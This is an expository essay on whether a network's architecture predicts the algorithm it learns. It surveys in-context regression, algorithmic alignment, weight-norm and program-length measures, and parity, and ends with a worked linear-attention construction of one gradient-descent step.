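# Architectural Defaults as Predictors of the Algorithms Neural Networks Learn

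## What does the claim say, and what would count as a test of it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its architecture is the fixed structure that determines which quantities the network multiplies and adds, in what order, and where it uses the weights. Training sets the weights from data. For most tasks, many settings of the weights give correct answers, and different settings can carry out different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers usually examine its internals after training, which is slow and often inconclusive.

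A proposed shortcut is to predict a network's algorithm from its architecture instead. An *architectural default* is an algorithm that a given architecture can carry out with few, small or simply arranged weights (the field has no standard term for this). If training tends to produce architectural defaults, someone who knows the architecture and the task could predict the learned algorithm before inspecting the trained network.

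### Networks, training and attention

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the parts that specify a deep learning system. There is an architecture $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. There is a dataset, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network does on it. Last comes a learning rule, usually some form of gradient descent:

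$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights before the first step, called the *initialization*, are typically small random numbers.

If a trained network runs some algorithm, the architecture may be responsible, but so may the data, the starting weights or the optimiser (the learning rule with its settings). The starting weights can have a large effect. Simon and colleagues describe a small network whose weights reorganise around the structure of the task when its output starts at a small scale, but barely move when it starts at a large scale, even though the loss still falls.

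Most of the evidence concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector. In their survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its layers as reading from and writing to a shared *residual stream*. Layer $\ell$ receives the vectors $h_{\ell-1}$ and makes two additions to them:

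$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Since the layers only add to the stream, the vector at the end is the original input plus one contribution from each component, and a researcher can examine each contribution separately.

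Attention needs writing out, because much of the argument turns on its exact form. An attention head multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its output at position $j$ is

$$\text{softmax attention:}\quad \sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j/\sqrt{d})}\,v_i \qquad\qquad \text{linear attention:}\quad \sum_i (k_i^\top q_j)\,v_i$$

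where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. One more learned matrix then maps the result back into the residual stream. With the softmax, the coefficients on the values are positive and sum to one, so the head outputs a weighted average. Linear attention is the simplification that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, adopt for much of their analysis. Its coefficients can be negative or of any size, and the output is a plain sum of products. Queries, keys and values are each linear in the tokens, so one layer of linear attention can add only cubic polynomials of its input to the stream. That is a severe restriction, and it makes linear attention a convenient laboratory animal: one can write down by hand everything a single layer is able to do.

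### In-context linear regression

A language model can often translate a French word if its prompt contains a few other French words with their English translations. This is an example of *in-context learning*, in which a network uses examples in its input to do a new task while its weights stay the same. With natural language, it is hard to tell whether the network has learned anything from the examples or has only recognised a task from its training.

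Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made the problem tractable by replacing translation with linear regression. Each prompt has the form

$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}), \qquad y_i = w^\top x_i$$

and the network must output $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The hidden rule $w$ is new and random in every prompt, so the network cannot keep the answer in its weights. Garg and colleagues used vectors of 20 dimensions and trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 32 million such rules. Von Oswald and colleagues use a variant that packs each pair into one token $(x_i, y_i)$ and enters the query as $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$, with a zero where the answer belongs.

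The trained transformer came close to least squares, the standard method of finding the linear rule with the smallest squared error. The transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02 given 20 examples, where least squares is exact, and 0.0006 given 40. Memory cannot account for this accuracy, because Garg and colleagues calculated that a network that only picked the best of the 32 million rules seen in training would have an error of about 0.2.

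The task is useful for studying which algorithm a network learns because statisticians worked out the candidates long ago: inverting a matrix, taking repeated gradient steps on the examples in the prompt, averaging the products $y_i x_i$, or copying the answers of the nearest neighbours. Garg and colleagues could rule out the last two, which do far worse than the network did, but their error curves could not distinguish between procedures whose answers all approach least squares.

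Such procedures differ in *mechanism* rather than *behaviour*. Barez and colleagues define a behavioural study as one that examines input-output pairs on a finite test set. A mechanistic study examines the internal quantities and weights that produce the outputs. It usually yields a *circuit*, the part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

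Two mechanisms that behave the same way in training can behave differently on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. One possible rule, EQUAL-COUNT, accepts any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. A stricter rule, NESTED, also requires that, reading left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The rules disagree on strings like "())(", which EQUAL-COUNT accepts and NESTED rejects. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, the networks fell into clusters. Most followed one rule or the other, and a small group relied on the first symbol alone. No one-layer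 network learned NESTED. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and even on the random seed.

### Three strengths of the claim

"The architecture shapes what a network learns" can mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

On the weakest reading, the *limit claim*, the architecture limits what a network can learn. An algorithm is *expressible* if some setting of the weights carries it out and *learned* if training reaches such a setting. The limit claim is close to a truism, because training cannot reach a setting that does not exist, but finding where the limits lie still takes mathematical work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) relates them to depth, width, numerical precision, the encoding of token order and the length of the input. In *Transformers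 Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which points of a graph are connected as long as the graph's diameter is at most $3^L$. But results about limits seldom narrow the candidates to a single algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that many architectures can approximate any function, so in principle countless algorithms could solve a given task. Trained networks do not learn just any of these algorithms, and limits alone cannot explain why.

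The *preference claim* is a proposed explanation: among algorithms that fit the training data equally well, training favours those closest to the architecture. The general idea of such a preference is reasonable. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude solutions, from soft inductive biases, which only rank them. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit almost any data, yet it gives a straight line when the data lie on one. Wilson holds that an architecture can also supply a soft bias. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to the debate over language models and linguistics, contains a similar argument that soft constraints matter more than hard limits in large networks.

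A further claim is that the bias is towards whatever the architecture can carry out with few or small weights. One of Wilson's own cases fits this claim poorly. Convolutional networks are built so that shifting an image shifts their response in the same way, but vision transformers, which don't have this property built in, can show it more strongly after training than convolutional networks do.

Proving that an architecture can express an algorithm does not help either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers a theorem that a transformer can approximate ridge regression, a nearest-neighbour rule or a few steps of gradient descent, but warns that this does not show that training will find the right weights. Even when engineers design an architecture around a known algorithm, ordinary training can move the weights to a setting with no clear relation to that algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger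 and colleagues (2026) call this the *algorithmic alignment gap* in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. Their remedy is to start from weights that carry out the algorithm exactly and then restrict how far training can move them. This would be unnecessary if the architecture reliably produced the algorithm.

The *forecast claim* is the most ambitious: that one can measure closeness in advance and use it to predict the mechanism. This requires a score, computed from the architecture before training, that ranks the candidate algorithms. A universal ranking from simple to complex probably won't work. In the parentheses experiments, weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards EQUAL-COUNT but two-layer networks towards NESTED, and Li and colleagues infer that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings.

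Small architectural changes can have large effects, which is somewhat encouraging for the claim. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard nonlinear functions inside small transformers with curves tuned to a particular dataset. The curves are defined by 128 numbers, while the models have at least 40 million weights. In a study of more than 6,000 models, tuned curves improved training efficiency or final performance on all seven datasets, but curves tuned to mathematics questions did worse than the standard functions on ordinary language. However, Teney and colleagues found the curves by training and had no formula for predicting what a given architecture will learn easily. They also measured prediction error, whereas the forecast claim is about algorithms. Simon and colleagues are optimistic that deep learning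 will get a theory with falsifiable, quantitative predictions, but the theory they see emerging mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics, and forecasting a mechanism requires finer detail.

### Four tests of the evidence

A prediction is a stronger test if it is recorded before anyone inspects the network, because it is easy to explain afterwards why an architecture had to produce the algorithm someone found in it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the same causal checks. A researcher who starts with a trained network and a favourite algorithm may therefore find a match, when a colleague could equally have found one for another algorithm.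 Recording the prediction first removes much of the freedom to choose an algorithm that fits.

A forecast also provides little evidence if it could not have failed, so the architecture must be able to express more than one algorithm that solves the task. If it can express only one, finding that algorithm supports only the limit claim. In-context regression is a suitable task because transformers can solve it in several ways. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) showed that they can implement several regression algorithms, and that trained transformers shift between them depending on the model's capacity and the noise in the data. A useful forecast for this task would have to specify which algorithm a transformer will learn at a given size and noise level.

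Tests also differ in whether they check the mechanism or only the output. The regression results of Garg and colleagues are evidence about output, though unusually careful evidence, because they also tried prompts unlike those in training. Von Oswald and colleagues went further and compared the trained weights with a *weight construction*, a set of weights chosen by hand, in their case to perform a step of gradient descent. Other researchers look for the intermediate quantities an algorithm would need, or alter something inside the network and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were using that algorithm.

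Even internal evidence can mislead. Li and colleagues found that networks with attention heads that tracked violations of nesting usually followed NESTED. But when they flattened the attention patterns, networks with the most common type of these heads followed NESTED more closely than before, so the pattern had been interfering with the rule it predicted.

The final test is to change the architecture. If the architecture explains the algorithm, a network with different defaults should learn a different algorithm from the same data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran this test on a small pattern task. The network receives one example of the form ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and must complete a second one by the same rule. To detect an abstract representation of the rule, Li and Webb replaced the internal signal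 for one rule with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. This "flip rate" was 100% in a standard transformer. It was also 100% in a variant with separate MLP weights for each position and in another with identical queries, keys and values, and about 90% when a small network replaced the product of key and query. A plain MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed roughly twice as many training steps to master the task. The amount of training data mattered far more. In the standard transformer, the flip rate rose from near zero with 200 distinct training examples to 100% with 100,000.

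Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, rather than the architecture, is the main driver. That result would refute a prediction that only attention can produce such representations. It is weaker evidence against the preference claim, because a high flip rate shows that a network represents an abstract variable and uses it, and two architectures could compute the same variable in different ways. Li and Webb acknowledge that how the MLP computes it is an open question.

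The converse experiment, which fixes the architecture and changes the data, is just as informative. Ye and colleagues did this for graph connectivity. When most training graphs were within the $3^L$ limit, their transformer learned the general algorithm, but when most were beyond it, the same architecture learned a shortcut based on how many neighbours each point has. A forecast based on the architecture alone would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

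## How can closeness between an algorithm and an architecture be measured?

The forecast claim needs a score that ranks candidate algorithms before training begins. At least six are available, most of which researchers developed for other purposes, such as explaining why networks do well on new data. Three of them have short definitions in terms of $W_A$, the set of all weight settings with which an architecture carries out an algorithm $A$:

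$$\text{norm: } \min_{\theta\in W_A}\|\theta\| \qquad \text{distance: } \min_{\theta\in W_A}\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\| \qquad \text{share: } \Pr_{\theta\sim D}[\theta\in W_A]$$

The *smallest weight norm* is the overall size of the smallest weights that carry out $A$. *Distance from initialization* is how far those weights are from the starting weights $\theta^{(0)}$. *Share of weight space* is the probability that weights drawn at random from a distribution $D$ carry out $A$. The *number of units* is the smallest number of hidden units (a network's individual nonlinear elements) that $A$ requires. *Program length* is the length of the shortest program for $A$ in a fixed language, either general-purpose or modelled on transformers, such as RASP-L. *Algorithmic alignment* is the number of training examples a network needs to learn the separate steps of $A$. The prediction for each score is that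 training finds the candidate with the lowest value, or the highest for share of weight space.

It is hard to decide whether particular weights carry out $A$ or another algorithm with the same outputs, so most theorems replace $W_A$ with the set of weights that compute a given function. Under such a theorem, two regression methods that always return the same answer get the same score, so the score cannot be used to choose between them.

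### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, set out to explain why some architectures reason better than others with equal expressive power. They compared three ways of processing a set of objects. A plain MLP receives all the objects as one long vector. Deep Sets applies the same small MLP to each object, sums the results and passes the sum to a second MLP. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a vector $h_s$ for each object $s$ and updates it repeatedly from all pairs:

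$$h_s^{(k)} = \sum_t \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_s^{(k-1)},\, h_t^{(k-1)}\big)$$

An MLP can represent every function that a GNN can, so what each network can represent doesn't explain why GNNs often do better on new data. Xu and colleagues argue that a GNN has less to learn because its structure already contains part of the algorithm.

Their definition builds on *sample complexity*. For a function $f$, an error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the sample complexity $C(f,\epsilon,\delta)$ is the smallest number of training examples after which the learned function is within $\epsilon$ of $f$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Now take a network with $n$ modules and a target function $g$. Suppose that the network computes $g$ exactly when the functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ replace its modules. The network then aligns with $g$ to degree $M$ if

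$$n\cdot\max_i\, C(f_i,\epsilon,\delta)\;\le\; M$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. Because of the maximum, a single difficult step spoils the score, however easy the others are.

Applying the definition requires an estimate of how many examples each step takes to learn. Xu and colleagues bound this number by extending an earlier theorem about wide two-layer MLPs trained by gradient descent. If a step has the form $\sum_j \alpha_j(\beta_j^\top x)^{p_j}$, with every power $p_j$ equal to 1 or even, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to $\sum_j p_j|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j}$, apart from terms for the error and failure probability. The bound is therefore small for a short polynomial and large for a loop over many objects. For example, suppose the task is to sum $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all pairs of $\ell$ objects. A GNN's module learns the squared difference once, and the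 architecture does the adding. A single MLP has to learn roughly $\ell^2$ copies of the same function, so its bound is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$.

The main theorem states that a network that aligns with $g$ to degree $M$ can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, up to constant factors in the error and failure probability. It makes three assumptions. The first two, which are fairly mild, are that small changes in the training inputs change a learned module only slightly, and that the learned modules don't greatly magnify differences between inputs. The third is that training proceeds module by module, with correct labels for every intermediate step. Ordinary training supplies only the final answers, and labelling each step of an algorithm effectively specifies which algorithm to learn. The theorem therefore can't show that a network would learn that algorithm from final answers alone. Xu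 and colleagues leave a theory of ordinary training to future work and test that case by experiment.

Their central example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. It stores for each object $u$ the length of the best route found so far from a source, and in round $k$ updates it by

$$\text{dist}^{(k)}(u) = \min_v\big\{\text{dist}^{(k-1)}(v) + \text{cost}(v,u)\big\}$$

A round of a GNN has the same structure. The architecture already loops over rounds and objects, so the module only has to learn the update. An MLP would have to represent both the loops and the update in its weights.

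The experiment used a game that poses a shortest-path problem. A player must defeat a particular monster among ten and may fight only monsters stronger than the last one. Each move adds the distance times the difference in level to a total, and the network must output the lowest possible total. After training on 200,000 games, only GNNs with at least four rounds did well on new ones. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for these games, but a GNN with four reached 94% accuracy, and one with seven reached 95%. Xu and colleagues explain this by a variant of the algorithm that searches from both ends and meets in the middle, which halves the number of rounds. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Test accuracy also doesn't show whether a trained network searches from both ends, so the seven-round network could be running either version of the algorithm.

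Alignment predicted well which architecture would succeed. On finding the difference between the largest and smallest value in a set, a plain MLP reached 9% accuracy and Deep Sets 96%. When the objects were sorted first, which reduces the task to one subtraction, the MLP scored perfectly. On finding the two objects furthest apart, which requires comparing pairs, Deep Sets fell to 21% while GNNs exceeded 90%. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so the differences come from generalization. These experiments change the architecture and keep the data fixed, as a good test should, but they measure only accuracy, not how the networks compute their answers.

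### Counting non-zero weights

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts non-zero weights to study the network's mechanism rather than just its accuracy. Its GNN takes a minimum over neighbouring nodes instead of a sum, which brings it even closer to Bellman-Ford. With $L$ layers and MLPs of $m$ layers each, the GNN can implement $K$ steps of the algorithm using $mL+mK+K$ non-zero weights, or ten for two steps in a two-layer network with two-layer MLPs.

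Nerem and colleagues then constructed a small set of training graphs on which no network with fewer non-zero weights can be accurate. They proved that if a network's training error plus a small penalty per non-zero weight is close enough to the minimum, the network must approximately carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size. Proving the preference claim requires this kind of theorem, because it shows that a low total implies a particular algorithm.

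Gradient descent cannot minimize a count directly, so the experiments penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an $L_1$ penalty). The penalized network ended with a test error of 0.006 and weights close to the sparse Bellman-Ford pattern. The same architecture trained on the same graphs without the penalty ended with an error of 0.288. When Nerem and colleagues applied each two-step network three times in a row to compute six steps on graphs of 1,000 nodes, the unpenalized network's error rose from 0.018 to 0.095, while the penalized network's error stayed at about 0.004. So even with an architecture built to resemble Bellman-Ford, training needed a penalty that made the low-scoring solution the best one.

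*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee with a simpler training set and a penalty that gradient descent can handle directly. *MINAR* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits in networks of this kind and recovers the Bellman-Ford circuit from a trained GNN. It also reports a case that none of the six scores would predict. When the network was trained on both shortest paths and breadth-first search (exploring a graph outwards from a source), it learned a shortcut that derives the search result from the path distances. The easiest algorithm for a network to implement can therefore depend on what else it already computes.

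### Weight norm and the shortest program

Counting non-zero weights is the limit as $p \to 0$ of a family of norms, $\|\theta\|_p^p=\sum_i|\theta_i|^p$. With $p=2$, this is what weight decay usually penalizes. The norm is an attractive score because much of ordinary training already reduces it, so a proof that small weights mean a simple algorithm would partly explain why training favors simple algorithms. Two recent results come close to such a proof.

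Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights of a ResNet, a network whose layers add to a running vector much as a transformer's do, to the size of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version of Jacot's measure:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)=\sum_i |\theta_i|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\|$$

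$R$ is the total of a network's weights, each counted in proportion to its effect on the output. If $R$ is small, one can delete all but about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ connections while changing the output by at most $\epsilon$, then convert the remaining network into a circuit of roughly that size. Conversely, one can convert a small circuit for a function into a ResNet with small $R$.

Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates in the worst case, so minimizing $R$ only guarantees a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 100 gates, the limit is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, which doesn't rule out a circuit with 5,000. Jacot's measure also depends on smoothness, so a function with a sudden jump can have a high value even if a tiny circuit can compute it.

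The equivalence in Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, is sharper. It concerns a looped transformer, which applies one block of layers over and over and gains one position of working memory on each pass. The weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let $S(f)$ be the smallest value of $\sum_i|\theta_i/\delta|^p$ that a looped transformer computing $f$ can have. Musat proves that as $K(f)$ grows without limit,

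$$S(f)\cdot\frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)}\;\longrightarrow\;1$$

For very long programs, then, $S(f)$ is approximately $K/\log_2 K$.

One half of the proof turns a network with $N$ non-zero weights into a program by listing those weights. Recording each position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the program has about $N\log_2 N$ bits. The other half turns a program into a network. A looped transformer can simulate any computer, so a fixed part of the network acts as an interpreter, and the rest stores the program as a pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large matrix. The position of each non-zero weight encodes about $\log_2 K$ bits, so a program of $K$ bits needs about $K/\log_2 K$ non-zero weights.

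Length alone is not enough to predict which algorithm a looped transformer with small weights will run, because an algorithm's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes $K(f)$ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Suppose one language has a built-in operation for looking up an earlier token, and another needs 500 bits to define it. For a program of a million bits, the difference is 0.05%. But the constant can change which of two short algorithms is shorter. An algorithm that uses the operation might take 200 bits in the first language and 700 in the second, while another takes 300 bits in both. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the general point, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that any set of prior preferences amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some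 language.

Musat's formula does not depend on this constant because it describes the limit of very long programs. Musat expects the same equivalence for most looped architectures that can simulate any computer and have weights of fixed precision. If so, the formula is the same for all of them, and whatever makes an algorithm more natural for one architecture than for another is in the remainder, which the theorem does not determine.

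The remainder is not small for algorithms of realistic length. The matrix that stores the program in Musat's proof has about $K/(\log_2 K)^2$ rows and as many columns. If the program is shorter than 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, this matrix has fewer cells than the program has bits. At a million bits the construction works, but it uses about 375,000 non-zero weights, compared with about 50,000 for $K/\log_2 K$. Another construction might be more efficient, but a step of gradient descent or an induction head takes only a few lines of code, and the theorem gives no definite result for programs that short. The theorem also scores functions, so it cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, whatever their length.

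Both results concern the best possible weights, not the weights that training reaches. Musat states this limit explicitly, and Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent converges to such solutions to future work. The norm result also does not carry over to share of weight space. Musat shows that as looped transformers with independently drawn random weights grow larger, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce any output.

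Experiments on small tasks show that minimizing the norm and minimizing program length can favor different networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied a simple formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule, for which they knew a network that gives the correct answer on every string. That network was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, with or without a norm penalty, but it became one when they penalized the length of the network's description instead. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect networks. Training with a norm penalty, or with none, moved the weights away from the perfect solution, while a penalty on description length kept them there. These results are consistent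 with Musat's theorem, which compares only networks that compute the function exactly, whereas a penalized loss also lets training give up some accuracy in exchange for smaller weights.

### Parity under the six measures

Parity is a concrete example of the disagreements because we can work out most of the scores by hand. The input is a string of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is their product, which is $+1$ if the number of $-1$s is even and $-1$ if it is odd.

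By program length, parity is about as simple as a function can be. Write the bits as 0 and 1, keep one bit of memory $s$, and for each new bit $b$ replace $s$ with $|s-b|$. The length of the program does not depend on $d$. A looped network can copy it almost line by line, because

$$|s-b| = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-s),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Regardless of the string's length, the update takes two hidden units and six weights of size 1, plus a fixed mechanism for fetching the next bit. A network with one module per step also scores well on algorithmic alignment. Each step takes a fixed number of examples to learn, so $M$ grows only in proportion to $d$. A single MLP that receives all the bits at once must learn a product of $d$ factors, and Xu and colleagues' bound for that grows exponentially with $d$ if the inputs have unit length.

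A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no loop can compute parity in at least two quite different ways, which Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022) analyse in detail in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*. In one, the network counts by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function to the total. The function switches between $+1$ and $-1$ each time one more bit flips. It has $d-1$ bends, so about $d$ hidden units are enough.

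The other way is to compare the input with templates, which are fixed strings of $d$ bits, with $d$ even. If the input differs from a template in exactly half the positions, the template's parity determines the input's parity, because each difference flips the parity. A few hidden units can detect this case and output the right answer, or zero for any other input. Every input differs from some templates in exactly half the positions, so a network that adds the outputs of the detectors for all templates and rescales the sum is always correct.

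Ardeshir and colleagues compare the two using the $\mathcal{R}$-norm. To compute it, one scales the incoming weights of each hidden unit to length one and adds up the absolute values of the outgoing weights. A linear part of the output is not counted. For shallow networks, penalizing this norm is equivalent to weight decay. With $d=100$, each of the 99 bends in the zigzag adds 20 to the norm, for a total of 1,980. Each template detector has a norm of 40. An input is half-way from about 8% of the templates, so averaging the detectors and dividing by 0.08 gives a total of about 500.

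The template method therefore has the smallest norm, and counting uses the fewest units. The exact template network needs detectors for $2^{100}$ templates, though a random sample of templates gives a good approximation with on the order of $d^{3/2}$ units. The ranking by norm does not depend on these particular constructions. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that any network that works from a single weighted sum of the bits, as counting does, has a norm of at least order $d^{3/2}$, while the best network overall has a norm of order $d$. Two reasonable measures of closeness thus lead to different predictions about which algorithm the same architecture will learn for the same function.

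With incomplete data, the network of smallest norm may not compute parity. About $d$ random examples are enough in principle to identify a parity function, but Ardeshir and colleagues prove that with substantially fewer than $d^2$ examples, there is at least an even chance that every smallest-norm network that fits them is almost useless on new strings.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) describes a trade-off in transformers between the size of the weights and how strongly layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors inside the network, amplifies small differences. In transformers trained on parity, weight decay reduced the norm of the weights, but the amplification rose exponentially. A slight change to the weights ruins such solutions. This fits a finding cited in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), that transformers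 computing functions like parity occupy only a small volume of weight space. Measured by its share of weight space, parity is therefore far from the transformer, even though its program is only a few lines long.

The starting weights can matter more than any property of the solution. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent learns the parity of all $d$ bits efficiently when each starting weight is chosen at random from two values of opposite sign, but fails if enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights. The function's program length, the number of units it needs and its smallest norm are the same in both cases, so none of these scores can explain the difference. Distance from initialization does depend on the starting weights. For a model that is linear in its weights, it correctly predicts which solution is learned, because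 gradient descent on the squared error ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began. Neural networks have no such guarantee in general, and the paper's proof of failure relies on a different quantity, roughly how far the gradient at the starting weights points towards the target function.

### What can be computed before training

For most of the six measures, an upper limit is easy to find, because any program or weight construction that carries out an algorithm gives an upper limit on the length, norm or number of units it needs. But two upper limits are not enough to rank two algorithms, since either may have a smaller implementation that nobody has found. A secure forecast also needs a lower limit for the losing algorithm. Ardeshir and colleagues have one for counting, but such proofs are rare outside small networks. Sampling avoids the need for a proof but works only for common functions.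 *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) estimates shares of weight space from $10^8$ random networks with seven-bit inputs, and a sample of that size would miss most of the $2^{128}$ possible yes-or-no functions of seven bits.

| Measure | Information required | Can it be computed before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic alignment | The steps of the algorithm, the module that would learn each one, and the examples each step needs | Yes, as an upper limit for a given division into steps |
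| Smallest weight norm | The architecture and a choice of norm | Upper limit from a weight construction; exact growth rates for a few shallow networks |
| Number of units or non-zero weights | The architecture | Upper limit from a weight construction; a lower limit needs a proof for each task |
| Program length | A programming language | Upper limit from any working program; no general method finds the shortest one in a general-purpose language |
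| Share of weight space | The architecture and a distribution of random weights | By sampling, for common functions of a few inputs |
| Distance from initialization | The architecture and the actual starting weights | Upper limit from a weight construction; the nearest solution is hard to find |

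## Why does one layer of linear attention learn a step of gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand a set of weights that makes one layer of linear attention perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. When they trained such layers on linear regression, the layers learned almost exactly those weights. They say the construction motivated the experiments, so this is close to a real forecast, although both appeared in the same paper. It is harder to say how impressive the forecast is, because such a simple layer can compute little else.

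### From the loss on the prompt to the attention weights

"Gradient descent" refers to two separate processes here. One happens during training and adjusts the layer's weights over many prompts. The other happens after training, while the layer processes a single prompt, and adjusts the slopes $w$ of an implicit linear model that exists only for that prompt.

Suppose the prompt has $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The squared loss of the implicit model on these examples, and its gradient, are

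$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If the model starts at $w=0$, the term $w^\top x_i$ vanishes, and a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives

$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad w_1^\top x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x_q)\,y_i$$

The prediction on the right already has the form of linear attention, a sum of values weighted by key-query products. The keys have to be the inputs, the query has to be $x_q$, and the values have to be the labels, up to a constant factor. With tokens $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query token $(x_q,0)$, the following matrices are enough:

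$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

$W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and erase the label, while $W_V$ keeps the label and flips its sign. $P$, the matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream, sets the step size. The layer adds $-w_1^\top x_q$ to the zero in the query token, so the result must be multiplied by $-1$ to give the prediction. The minus sign is useful in the other tokens because it turns each label $y_j$ into $y_j-w_1^\top x_j$, the part of the label that the step has not explained. A further layer could take another step on what remains.

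As an example with one-dimensional inputs, take the context $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$, the query 3 and the step size 0.4.

| Token | Key | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by $\eta/N=0.2$ gives −6, and changing the sign gives the answer, 6. The implicit slope is 2, which is correct because both examples lie on the line $y=2x$.

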